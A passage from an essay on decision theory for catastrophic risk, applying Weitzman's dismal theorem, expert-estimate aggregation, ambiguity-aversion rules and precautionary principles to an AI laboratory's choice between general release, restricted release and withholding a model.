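Kenneth Arrow proved in 1974, as Millner recounts, that a utility function gives a finite expected utility for any gamble with a finite expected payoff if the function has a lower limit, rises with consumption and shows risk aversion. The value of an extra unit of consumption may still be infinite at zero consumption, as it is for the square root function. A decision-maker can therefore compare two policies even when Weitzman's measure, the value of a sure extra unit, is infinite. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*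 (2014), by Arrow and Marcel Priebsch, argues for utility with both upper and lower limits. Continuity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for expected utility, also supports a lower limit, because nobody could accept even a tiny chance of an infinitely bad outcome.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck instead limits the value of an extra unit of consumption. He argues that an unlimited value makes little sense, and that with a limit, its average value is finite even when the tail is heavy. A thin tail can then justify spending more than a heavy one.

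Weitzman's own numbers show how this can happen. He fitted a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution to the same estimates of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. If their concentration settles at 700 parts per million, the chance of at least 5°C of warming is 29% under the normal distribution and 25% under the Pareto. The chance of at least 10°C is 0.1% under the normal and 3.2% under the Pareto. The normal distribution is therefore slightly more worrying if 10°C would be hardly worse than 5°C, but the Pareto is much more worrying if 10°C would be a hundred times worse. Choosing a policy requires a judgment about how much worse the extreme outcomes are, as well as the shape of the tail.

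Millner offers a smooth function that avoids a sudden cutoff:

U(C) = ζ(ν + C/η)^(1−η)

The constant ζ sets the scale, and is negative when η is above 1. If ν is zero, this is the usual function with constant relative risk aversion. If ν is positive, both utility and the value of an extra unit stay finite at zero consumption. Millner tested this function with a very heavy-tailed distribution and η = 4. Raising ν from 0.001 to 1 reduced the value of a sure unit by a factor of about a hundred million. Raising ν beyond 1 made relatively little difference.

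Weitzman answered such corrections in advance by calling infinity "a side show". A limit on utility, a cutoff in the distribution or a value of life will always make the result finite, but it may still be very large and depend heavily on the choice of limit. As a rough example, he multiplied a one in twenty chance of human extinction by a value of life equal to 200 years' income, which gives a payment of ten years' income per person. That figure would be lower because the extinction is centuries away, and higher, perhaps considerably, because everyone dies. He admits that the calculation has serious flaws and uses it to show how hard it is to find a convincing upper limit.

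Both sides are partly right. Millner's results for ν above 1 show that a reasonable-looking function can make the extreme tail relatively unimportant, so a huge number is not inevitable. But his results for ν below 1 confirm Weitzman's point about sensitivity, and he says that choosing ν is an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

Even if every person's utility has a lower limit, the dismal theorem might still apply. Millner constructs a population in which each person has such a limit but some people are much more risk-averse than others. The sum of their utilities can still go to minus infinity, because a tiny, extremely risk-averse minority dominates it. This requires a population with no upper limit on risk aversion, which is hard to believe. Still, a survey of ordinary people's willingness to pay may miss the few whose preferences would matter most to the total.

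### Why an infinite value doesn't require unlimited spending

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange made a simpler objection in 2009, which Millner restates. Weitzman calculated the value of the first tiny unit of protection. If that value is infinite, people should buy some protection, but it doesn't determine how much they should buy.

For example, suppose there is a 99% chance that future consumption will be the same as today's and a 1% chance that it will be zero. Risk aversion is 2, and people can store consumption safely for the future. The first stored unit is infinitely valuable because people might have nothing without it. But once they have stored a little, their consumption can't fall to zero, and the next unit is worth less. The best amount to store is about 13% of today's consumption, or about 6% if the chance of losing everything is 0.1%.

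Weitzman had already conceded in his 2009 article that even when willingness to pay approaches 100% of consumption in his model, this doesn't mean people should spend 100% of consumption on climate change.

Millner doesn't think this objection defeats the theorem, because storing consumption safely is unrealistic. Cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely but guarantees nothing. He therefore builds a model in which spending only makes the tail thinner. If the probability density of warming T falls as T^(−g), and consumption at high temperatures falls as T^(−γ), expected utility is finite only when

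g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

With g = 2 and γ = 2, which Millner takes from earlier climate research, risk aversion must be below 1.5. With γ = 6.7, an estimate based on Weitzman's later work, it must be below 1.15. If spending can't raise g enough to satisfy the condition, the total amount worth paying has no limit either. But this result still depends on utility having no lower limit, so anyone who accepts the asteroid objection can reject it.

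### What remains of the theorem

Cost-benefit analysis does not have to recommend unlimited sacrifice. The claim that it must depends on assuming infinite disutility at zero consumption, and that assumption leads to absurd choices even when everyone knows the probabilities. Weitzman never drew this claim from his theorem.

His claim about sensitivity still holds. When a catastrophe could be extremely large and there are few data about its tail, the recommended policy can depend mainly on how analysts value the catastrophe and which tail they assume. The two climate distributions above have the same median and the same 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C of warming when carbon dioxide doubles. But at 700 parts per million, the chance of 10°C of warming is about 30 times higher under one than under the other. No critic has shown how to choose between such distributions from the data alone.

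This weaker claim affects how to do the calculation. Weitzman warns that most simulations that average random scenarios never reach the worst outcomes. A simulation of 100,000 random scenarios has about a 90% chance of missing a one-in-a-million event. If that event is human extinction, valued at the earlier cap of $80 quadrillion, missing it leaves out an expected loss of $80 billion, which is twice the benefit of general release in the release example.

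Weitzman recommends sampling more of the worst scenarios, including ones that destroy 99% of consumption or more, and then weighting them by their probability. He also wants analysts to show how the answer changes with different formulas for extreme damage. This is good advice for AI labs too, though it shows the uncertainty without reducing it.

### Testing the assumptions on a release

Economists have barely applied the theorem to AI. Weitzman includes "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes and suggests that each may deserve its own analysis. Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" in a similar list. Neither went further. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much existential risk a social planner would tolerate for faster growth after an AI takeover, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. It finds a "remarkable willingness to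 pay" and concludes that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But its scenarios concern AI as a whole, not one company's decision. The analysis below therefore extends the theorem to a single release, which none of these economists has done in published work.

Weitzman's assumption about limited data fits AI well. He compares dangers by how much people know about them from observation (n) and from general principles (k). For asteroids, n is high because astronomers know a lot about orbits and past collisions. For genetically modified crops, he argues that k is fairly high, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and the modified plants are unlikely to outcompete wild ones. For advanced AI, both are low. A laboratory may have records of a billion ordinary conversations, but these are evidence about the middle of the distribution, and it has no record of catastrophes.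 Evolution also gives no comparable reason to expect a new model to be harmless.

The structure of Weitzman's model fits less well. He assumes that a single unknown spread, s, governs all outcomes, from slightly disappointing growth to total collapse. Millner sees no good argument that such a number exists, even for climate change. The assumption is even less plausible for AI, because a takeover or an engineered pandemic would be a separate event, not an unusually bad year of economic growth.

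Millner also notes that another standard method for choosing the initial weights would make them fall exponentially as s rises, which would thin the tail. That change alone would not remove the infinity, because if growth is normal for any given s, the value of a sure unit rises with the exponential of s squared, which outpaces any exponential decline in the weights. For a release, it is more useful to ask whether the size of the harm has a limit.

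The dismal theorem doesn't apply to the original release example, where the possible loss is $10 trillion, less than a tenth of the world's annual output. Even if the whole loss came out of one year's consumption and everyone shared it equally, nobody's consumption would approach zero. With a risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar would be worth only about a fifth more than before. Uncertainty about p, the probability of the loss, can't make the expected loss infinite either. However much experts disagree about p, it can't exceed 1, so the expected loss can't exceed $10 trillion.

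Extinction is the case where the dismal theorem might apply. Weitzman describes catastrophe as consumption falling toward zero, but extinction leaves nobody to consume. Millner calls it absurd to analyze such a collapse without counting the change in population. Weitzman's formula uses the average utility of the people alive, which is undefined if there are none. One alternative Millner recommends subtracts a fixed positive amount from the utility of each life and adds up the results. An empty world then has a value of zero, so extinction is a finite loss as long as the lives it prevents have a finite total value.

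Suppose that the catastrophe in the release example is extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion. This leaves out future generations. Everything else in the example stays the same:

| Chance of extinction under general release | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 4.3 million | General release |
| Between 1 in 4.3 million and 1 in 640,000 | Restricted release |
| Above 1 in 640,000 | Withholding |

If a catastrophe has infinite disutility and withholding the model is completely safe, the laboratory should withhold it at any chance of catastrophe above zero, whereas a finite loss always leaves some chance small enough to accept. But no existing test could show whether the chance is one in 500,000 or one in 5 million, and giving future generations ten times the weight of people alive now would make the acceptable chance about eleven times smaller. Expected utility therefore gives a definite answer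 for each set of assumptions, but the laboratory can't know which answer applies to its model.

Withholding a model is not completely safe, because other developers may release similar ones and the world may lose a tool that would have helped against other dangers. Weitzman similarly says that climate policy needs to weigh the tail risks of a solution, such as buried carbon dioxide escaping, against those of the problem.

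If extinction is infinitely bad and remains possible whatever the laboratory does, then general release, restricted release and withholding all have an expected utility of minus infinity. The calculation can't rank them, so it gives no reason to prefer withholding. If the loss is finite, the risk common to every option cancels out, and only the differences between the options matter. Nordhaus similarly observes that if no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, those impacts are irrelevant to the choice of policy.

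The same reasoning applies to a company that causes only a small share of the total risk. If extinction is infinitely bad, a thousandth of the risk is as unacceptable as all of it, because a thousandth of infinity is still infinite. With a finite loss, the share can decide the answer. Suppose the chance of extinction from all AI this year is one in 10,000, and that rivals would not replace any of the laboratory's benefits:

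| Share of the risk added by general release | General release ($bn) | Restricted release ($bn) | Withholding ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 23.4 | 0 |
| 1% | −40 | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | −760 | −135 | 0 |

The expected loss from all AI is $8 trillion in every row, 200 times the benefit of the release. But a laboratory that adds 0.1% of the risk should release its model generally, while one that adds 10% should withhold it.

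## Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

In the release example, a less than sevenfold increase in p, the chance of a catastrophe during the year, moves the best choice from general release to withholding. Published estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than that. A decision-maker can combine such estimates into one number and keep using expected value, or use a rule that works with a range of probabilities.

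### How far apart the estimates are

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

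The choice of sample makes a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organizers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most researchers. They also answered more than two years later, when AI was much more capable.

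For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts answered a narrower question between May 19 and June 10, 2026. They estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. The median answers were:

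| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of AI going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

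Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions, such as the chance of extinction or of disempowerment, within a decade or within a century. Even one person's estimate can be presented with different meanings. The OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* repeats Amodei's 10–25% after a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, but makes it conditional on the world failing to regulate AI properly.

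The format of a question can affect estimates even more. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered with odds, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of about one in 15 million.

But some of the disagreement is real. The institute also brought together 22 people from both sides of the debate. The worried side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, the skeptics put it at 0.12%, and neither side moved much during the study. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried side gave a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the skeptics gave 30%, so much of their dispute may be about timing. Experts also roughly agree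 about smaller disasters with superforecasters, people who have strong records on earlier forecasting questions. In the 2026 survey, experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%.

Agreement can mislead too. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much of the same text, probably including the published surveys, so their answers are not independent. People also copy one another. Lichtenberg describes "availability cascades", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

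None of these figures is an estimate of p. A 5% chance by 2050 is about 0.2% a year for all AI together, and a release that accounts for a twentieth of that adds 0.01%. But the catastrophe in that survey kills at least 800 million people, and one that kills a million, as in the release example, should be more likely. The laboratory still has to estimate p from scenarios, and the surveys are mainly a warning that other informed people could get a very different answer.

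### Averaging the estimates

Suppose one expert tells the laboratory that p is 0.01% and another says 2%. The arithmetic mean adds the two estimates and divides by two. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root. They lead to different decisions:

| Method | Combined p | General release ($bn) | Restricted release ($bn) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.005% | −60.5 | 4.9 | Restricted |
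| Geometric mean | 0.14% | 25.9 | 22.2 | General |

The right mean depends on why the experts disagree. The arithmetic mean is correct if each expert has an even chance of being right. The true probability would then be 0.01% in half of cases and 2% in the other half, so a catastrophe would follow about 1% of releases. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts misjudged the same evidence, each by some random factor. An estimate ten times too high then cancels one ten times too low.

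Each method also gives some people too much influence. If nine experts say 0.01% and a tenth says 2%, the arithmetic mean is 0.21%, so the tenth expert alone changes the decision from general to restricted release. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and some researchers in the 2023 survey did answer 0%. The median avoids both problems, but it doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are.

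The arithmetic mean is probably the better default for a release decision, because expected loss rises in proportion to p and an estimate of 2% might be correct. The laboratory should still give more weight to an estimate that comes with a worked scenario than to a number without one. It can't weight experts by their track record, because nobody has a record of successfully predicting AI catastrophes.

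### When the safety argument may be wrong

A laboratory that trusts only its own estimate still has to allow for mistakes in it. If a safety report concludes that p is 0.01%, this is the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, correct for this with a standard formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

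Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the laboratory's argument is unsound, and a 10% chance of catastrophe in that case. Then

p = 0.01% × 0.95 + 10% × 0.05 ≈ 0.51%

General release now loses about $11 billion on average, while restricted release gains about $15 billion. About 98% of p comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so reducing the report's own figure would barely lower p. To justify general release, the laboratory would have to reduce the chance of a flaw in the argument to below about 1.8%.

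Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The 5% in the example is higher than either figure, but an argument about a new AI model has many steps and little established theory behind it.

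One of their examples is the particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had calculated that its chance of producing a particle that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The physicists had used the Earth's survival so far as evidence, but nobody could have observed anything else. The corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year.

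So a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. As Ord and colleagues acknowledge, this makes P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, the hardest part of the formula to estimate. A reasonable starting estimate is the probability the laboratory would have assigned before it saw the argument. In the release example, 10% is high for one model in one year. At 1%, p is 0.06% and general release is again the best option.

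When a report's risk estimate is moderate, a mistake in it might just as easily mean the true risk is lower as higher. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can't be much lower and could be much higher.

Ord and colleagues argue that the correction wouldn't block everything, even though every argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument shrinks the problem. In their main test case, the safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, physicists gave reasons to think that any black hole the collider produced would evaporate. They also used the survival of old, dense stars to show that a black hole that didn't evaporate would grow too slowly to matter.

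In the release example, a second independent argument with its own 5% chance of failing would reduce p from 0.51% to about 0.035% and justify general release. But arguments about AI often share assumptions, for example that a model can't hide its abilities from testers. If the second argument fails half the time when the first one does, p is 0.26% and restricted release remains best.

### Ellsberg's urn

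Averaging and the correction for flawed arguments both produce a single value of p. Some decision theorists think people who don't know the odds shouldn't have to act as if they did. Daniel Ellsberg published their standard example in 1961.

An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. A player bets on the color of one randomly drawn ball and wins $10 if the bet is right. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, because they know a third of the balls are black. Many of them would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow", because they know two thirds of the balls are red or yellow.

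No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring black to red implies that black is more likely than red. But "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both win if the ball is yellow, so preferring "red or yellow" implies that red is more likely than black. The two choices violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an event that gives the same result whichever option is chosen should not affect the decision.

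Followers of Savage regard the choices as a mistake, but Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) disagree in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*. They point out that people often stick to these choices even after someone explains how they conflict with Savage's principles, and argue that those principles need not define rationality when information is incomplete or contradictory. They also object to merging conflicting scientific estimates into one distribution, because the spread of the estimates shows how little anyone knows.

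### Three rules for a range of probabilities

Suppose the laboratory considers every p between 0.001% and 2% plausible. The table shows how each option does, in billions of dollars, at both ends of the range and at 0.01%. Two of the rules below compare the figures in the last two columns.

| Option | p = 0.001% | p = 0.01% | p = 2% | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 39.9 | 39 | −160 | −160 | 160 |
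| Restricted release | 25.0 | 24.8 | −15 | −15 | 15 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39.9 |

Expected value at p = 0.01% favors general release. **Maxmin expected utility**, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, judges each option f by its lowest expected utility over a set C of plausible probabilities:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest V. In Ellsberg's urn, the share of red balls could be anything from zero to two thirds. The lowest expected winnings are $3.33 for black against zero for red, and $6.67 for "red or yellow" against $3.33 for "black or yellow", so the rule reproduces the common choices. In the release example it favors withholding, because withholding has a V of 0 and the two kinds of release have −15 and −160. Neither kind of release gets better as p rises, so maxmin uses the highest p in the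 range, and the choice would be the same whether the lower end were 0.001% or 1.9%.

**Minimax regret**, from Savage's work in 1951, compares each option with the best choice in hindsight. If U(a, p) is the expected utility of option a at probability p, then

regret(a, p) = max over b of U(b, p) − U(a, p)

Under minimax regret, the decision-maker picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative. General release could turn out $160 billion worse than withholding, and withholding could turn out $39.9 billion worse than general release. Restricted release is never more than $15 billion worse than the best option, so the decision-maker chooses it. If the lower end of the probability range stays at 0.001%, they would still choose restricted release for any upper end from about 0.4% to 3.2%. Under maxmin, they would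 choose it only for an upper end between about 0.19% and 1.25%.

The laboratory needs a range of probabilities to get this answer from minimax regret. If it applied the rule to the outcomes alone, it would compare a loss of about $10 trillion with a forgone benefit of $40 billion and withhold the model however unlikely the catastrophe was.

**Smooth ambiguity aversion**, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, takes account of how plausible each estimate is. The decision-maker gives each estimate m a weight q_m, calculates the expected utility EU_m of an option under that estimate, and adds up the results after applying a function φ:

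V(a) = Σ q_m × φ(EU_m(a))

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility with the weighted average of the estimates. If φ curves downward, bad results count for more than good ones, much as risk aversion makes losses count for more than gains. Suppose the laboratory gives 95% of the weight to p = 0.001% and 5% to p = 2%, and uses φ(x) = −e^(−kx), where x is in billions of dollars and a larger k means more aversion to ambiguity. The next table converts each result back into an equally good certain sum:

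| Aversion to ambiguity | General release ($bn) | Restricted release ($bn) | Withholding ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k near 0) | 29.9 | 23.0 | 0 |
| Moderate (k = 0.01) | 12.2 | 22.6 | 0 |
| Strong (k = 0.25) | −148 | −3.0 | 0 |

The best option changes from general release to restricted release and then to withholding, even though the evidence stays the same. The rule in effect gives more weight to the estimates under which an option does badly. With moderate aversion, the laboratory evaluates general release as if the weight on the 2% estimate were 28% instead of 5%. For restricted release, where less can be lost, the weight rises only to about 7%.

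### When ambiguity aversion favors precaution

Millner and colleagues applied smooth ambiguity aversion to climate policy. They took 20 published distributions for how much the world warms when carbon dioxide doubles, gave them equal weight, and used Nordhaus's climate model to value cuts in emissions. On their scale of aversion, 0 is neutral, and earlier experiments suggest that 5 to 10 is plausible.

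With the model's usual damage formula, 5°C of warming costs 6.5% of world output. A policy designed to keep carbon dioxide at no more than twice its preindustrial level is worth 0.63% of consumption to a society that is neutral about ambiguity, and 0.76% to one with an extreme ambiguity aversion of 50. For a stricter target of one and a half times the preindustrial level, the same increase in aversion raises the value from about 0.09% to 0.25%. Both differences are small compared with total consumption.

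They then used a formula in which 5°C of warming reduces output by 25%. Ambiguity aversion now greatly changed the value of cutting emissions, especially when relative risk aversion was well above 1. This is expected, because disagreement about warming matters little if even the worst estimate leads to mild damage. Similarly, a tenfold disagreement about p would hardly affect a release decision if the catastrophe would cost $10 billion.

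Millner and colleagues also prove that ambiguity aversion lowers the best level of precaution if precautions help most under the estimates where people are already well off. It raises that level if precautions help most under the estimates where people are worst off, because they then narrow the gap between good and bad cases.

The release example fits the cautious case, since restricting the model helps most when p is high. But withholding the model could also carry an uncertain risk. Suppose vetted defenders could use it to prevent a $10 trillion attack whose probability is between zero and 1%. The worst-case expected loss from withholding then rises from zero to $100 billion, while the worst case for restricted release is still $15 billion, so maxmin favors restricted release. It would do so for any upper estimate of the attack's probability above 0.15%. A laboratory that considers only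 the uncertain harm from release will therefore make these rules look more cautious than they are.

### Changing plans and avoiding information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that people who make Ellsberg's choices will behave absurdly when a decision has several stages. Suppose someone who uses maxmin plans to bet on "red or yellow" instead of "black or yellow", and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The chance of red is now between zero and two thirds, and the chance of black is between one third and one. Under maxmin, the person now prefers black and abandons the plan, even though yellow would have paid the same under both bets. If the original plan required a small fee, the person has paid it and ended up with a bet that was available for free.

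Someone who expects to change plans in this way may prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow. A laboratory could avoid a safety test for the same reason. Suppose it is confident that p is 1%, so restricted release is worth $5 billion. Half of all comparable models pass a new test, but nobody knows whether the dangerous ones tend to pass or fail. If the dangerous ones all fail, p is 2% after a fail and zero after a pass. If they all pass, the two figures switch. After either result, then, p could be anywhere from zero to 2%, and maxmin favors withholding. The laboratory would lose $5 billion, by its original estimate, if it looked at the result.

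In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi agrees that it is irrational to end up with a bet that is certain to be worse because of an unforeseen change of plans. But someone who values information may still refuse it to commit themselves to a plan they prefer, if the information would stop them from carrying it out. A theory can fully meet only two of three conditions: it allows every attitude to ambiguity, it requires people to stick to their plans, and it requires them to ignore possibilities that no longer exist. Siniscalchi thinks the choice of which condition to relax is a matter of preference that no general standard of rationality settles.

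A laboratory could try to commit itself more easily by promising, before the test, to restrict the model whatever the result. But few regulators would accept a promise to ignore evidence about safety. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use maxmin to decide whether to run a test, but a weaker reason not to use it for a single decision once the tests are finished.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the aversion to ambiguity in Ellsberg's choices as a habit carried over from situations in which an opponent can rig the odds. The habit is sensible there but a mistake with an urn that nobody has rigged. If they are right, aversion to ambiguity may be more sensible in AI deployment decisions than in bets on urns, because attackers look for the safeguards most likely to fail and a misaligned model might behave well only during tests.

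### Who chooses the range

Maxmin's choice depends entirely on the top of the range. If the laboratory raises its upper limit from 1.2% to 1.3%, the choice changes from restricted release to withholding. If the range has to include every estimate that some expert defends, maxmin will nearly always favor withholding. A laboratory that wants to release its model therefore has a reason to dismiss the highest estimates, while opponents of the release have a reason to include them.

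Smooth ambiguity aversion makes the limits of the range for p less important, but it requires weights on the values within that range. Millner and colleagues concede that the theory gives no guidance on choosing them. Someone unsure about the weights might need a second set to reflect that uncertainty, then a third, without end. Any range for p also leaves out catastrophes that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues want scenario writers to narrow that gap.

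Defenders of these rules can reply that expected value requires an even more specific judgment, since someone has to choose a single p. A published range at least shows which estimates the laboratory took seriously. This reply works best if the laboratory has to give reasons for excluding an estimate, and if an outside body sets the range before anyone knows which option the range will favor.

### Options that nobody would choose

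Minimax regret depends less on the exact range, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options ranks first, as the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Expected value and maxmin don't have this defect.

Suppose the laboratory could also withhold its model and spend $60 billion on public defenses against similar models. In billions of dollars, this is worth 4,500p − 60, which is a loss of almost $60 billion at p = 0.001% and a gain of $30 billion at p = 2%. The largest regrets become:

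| Option | Without the defense program ($bn) | With the defense program ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 160 | 190 |
| Restricted release | 15 | 45 |
| Withholding | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| Defense program | | 99.9 |

The laboratory rejects the program because the program's regret is also large. But including it as an option changes the laboratory's choice from restricted release to withholding. If p is 2%, the program is now the best choice in hindsight, and restricted release falls $45 billion short of it.

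A defender of minimax regret can answer that regret should depend on what was possible. Someone who could have prevented a disaster has more to regret than someone who couldn't. This is a fair description of how people feel after a bad outcome, but it doesn't explain why a rejected program should make withholding better than restricted release. The rule also lets anyone who controls the list of options influence the result. A laboratory that uses it should therefore settle the list before calculating any regrets, and check whether its choice stays the same when it removes the options it would never take.

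## Precautionary rules and rules for ignoring remote risks

Maxmin expected utility needs at least a range of probabilities, but a precautionary principle calls for protection against a serious enough threat even when nobody has established how likely it is. Other rules depart from expected value in the opposite direction and ignore any outcome whose probability is below a cut-off, however bad it would be. The two approaches can conflict. If a release had a one in 100,000 chance of causing human extinction, many precautionary principles would forbid it, while a rule with a cut-off of one in 10,000 would ignore the danger.

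### Harm, evidence and response

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that all precautionary principles share a structure, in which a certain kind of harm, together with a certain amount of evidence that it could happen, triggers a certain response. Changing any of these parts produces a different rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes many such rules. Three examples, in order of increasing strictness, are the Rio Declaration from a 1992 United Nations conference, the Wingspread statement written in 1998 by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, and a rule the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed in 2003.

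| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Harm to health or the environment | Some, even if cause and effect are not fully established | Take precautions, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
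| Peterson | An outcome worse than a fixed level | Any probability above zero | Rule out the option |

In the release example, a rule like Rio's would not let the laboratory skip vetting users just because p is uncertain, but the vetting would still have to be worth its cost. A rule like Wingspread's would require the laboratory to show that its model is safe. Peterson's rule, with the limit set at 100,000 deaths, would rule out both kinds of release at any p above zero. It would also rule out withholding the model if there were any chance of a disaster that large without it, leaving no options.

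Assigning the burden of proof means little without setting a standard of proof. A laboratory might well be able to show that p is below 1%, but no current test could show that it is below one in a billion. Where the burden falls still affects who looks for evidence. A company has a reason to investigate if it must show that its product is safe, but may prefer not to if the product is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise.

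A milder form of precaution adjusts the estimate. Toxicologists usually divide a dose that is acceptable in animals by 100 to set a limit for people. Until it had better evidence, a laboratory could similarly multiply its estimate of p by ten. An estimate of 0.05% would then count as 0.5%, and the laboratory would restrict its model instead of releasing it generally. Critics object that giving extra weight to evidence of harm distorts people's beliefs. This is less of a problem if the laboratory publishes both figures and treats the higher one as a safety margin.

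### When the worst case should decide

Maximin is a rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities at all. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that it is reasonable under conditions he adapted from John Rawls. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, quotes his example. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should probably choose B. Gardiner's conditions are:

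- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

In the release example, a million deaths is unacceptable, and a scenario with some evidence for every link would count as realistic. According to Hopster, scholars who otherwise disagree about precaution agree that a far-fetched threat doesn't justify it. The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the gains they would give up. A society might happily do without the $40 billion of benefit for a year if it consists of quicker office work, but nobody should treat it as unimportant if it consists of 4,000 lives saved through better medicine.

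Maximin also gives no weight to a precaution that makes a catastrophe less likely but no less severe, so it may help a laboratory decide whether to release a model but not how. If the catastrophe happens, the net loss is $9,960 billion under general release and $9,975 billion under restricted release, because restricting the model reduces its benefit. Maximin therefore ranks withholding first, general release second and restricted release last, even though a catastrophe is a fifth as likely under restricted release as under general release.

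The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has both defended and criticized worst-case rules. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he supported special precautions when catastrophe is possible. Two of his reasons were that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of enormous losses, and that politicians delay when the costs of a precaution come long before its benefits. Both are reasons to calculate expected value properly rather than replace it. Only his third reason, that people sometimes can't assign probabilities, supports a different rule.

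Sunstein was more critical by 2020, when he called the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though attractive in some situations (*Maximin*, 2020). In two of these situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may favor eliminating the worst case anyway. The others involve heavy tails or unknown probabilities.

In his 2024 article, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and cost $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but one who doesn't mind losing $10 million could sensibly allow it. Sunstein also imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other very bad hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends everything on preventing the first catastrophe,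 it has nothing left for the hazards that will probably happen.

Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for infinitely risk-averse people. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes probabilities that people may not have, but he concedes that the objection could hold when people know a range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. A laboratory that has worked through its scenarios usually has at least a rough range, so it may not need a worst-case rule. If every plausible value of p is between 0.2% and 1.2%, restricted release has the highest expected value across that range, and the laboratory can choose it without settling on a single estimate of p.

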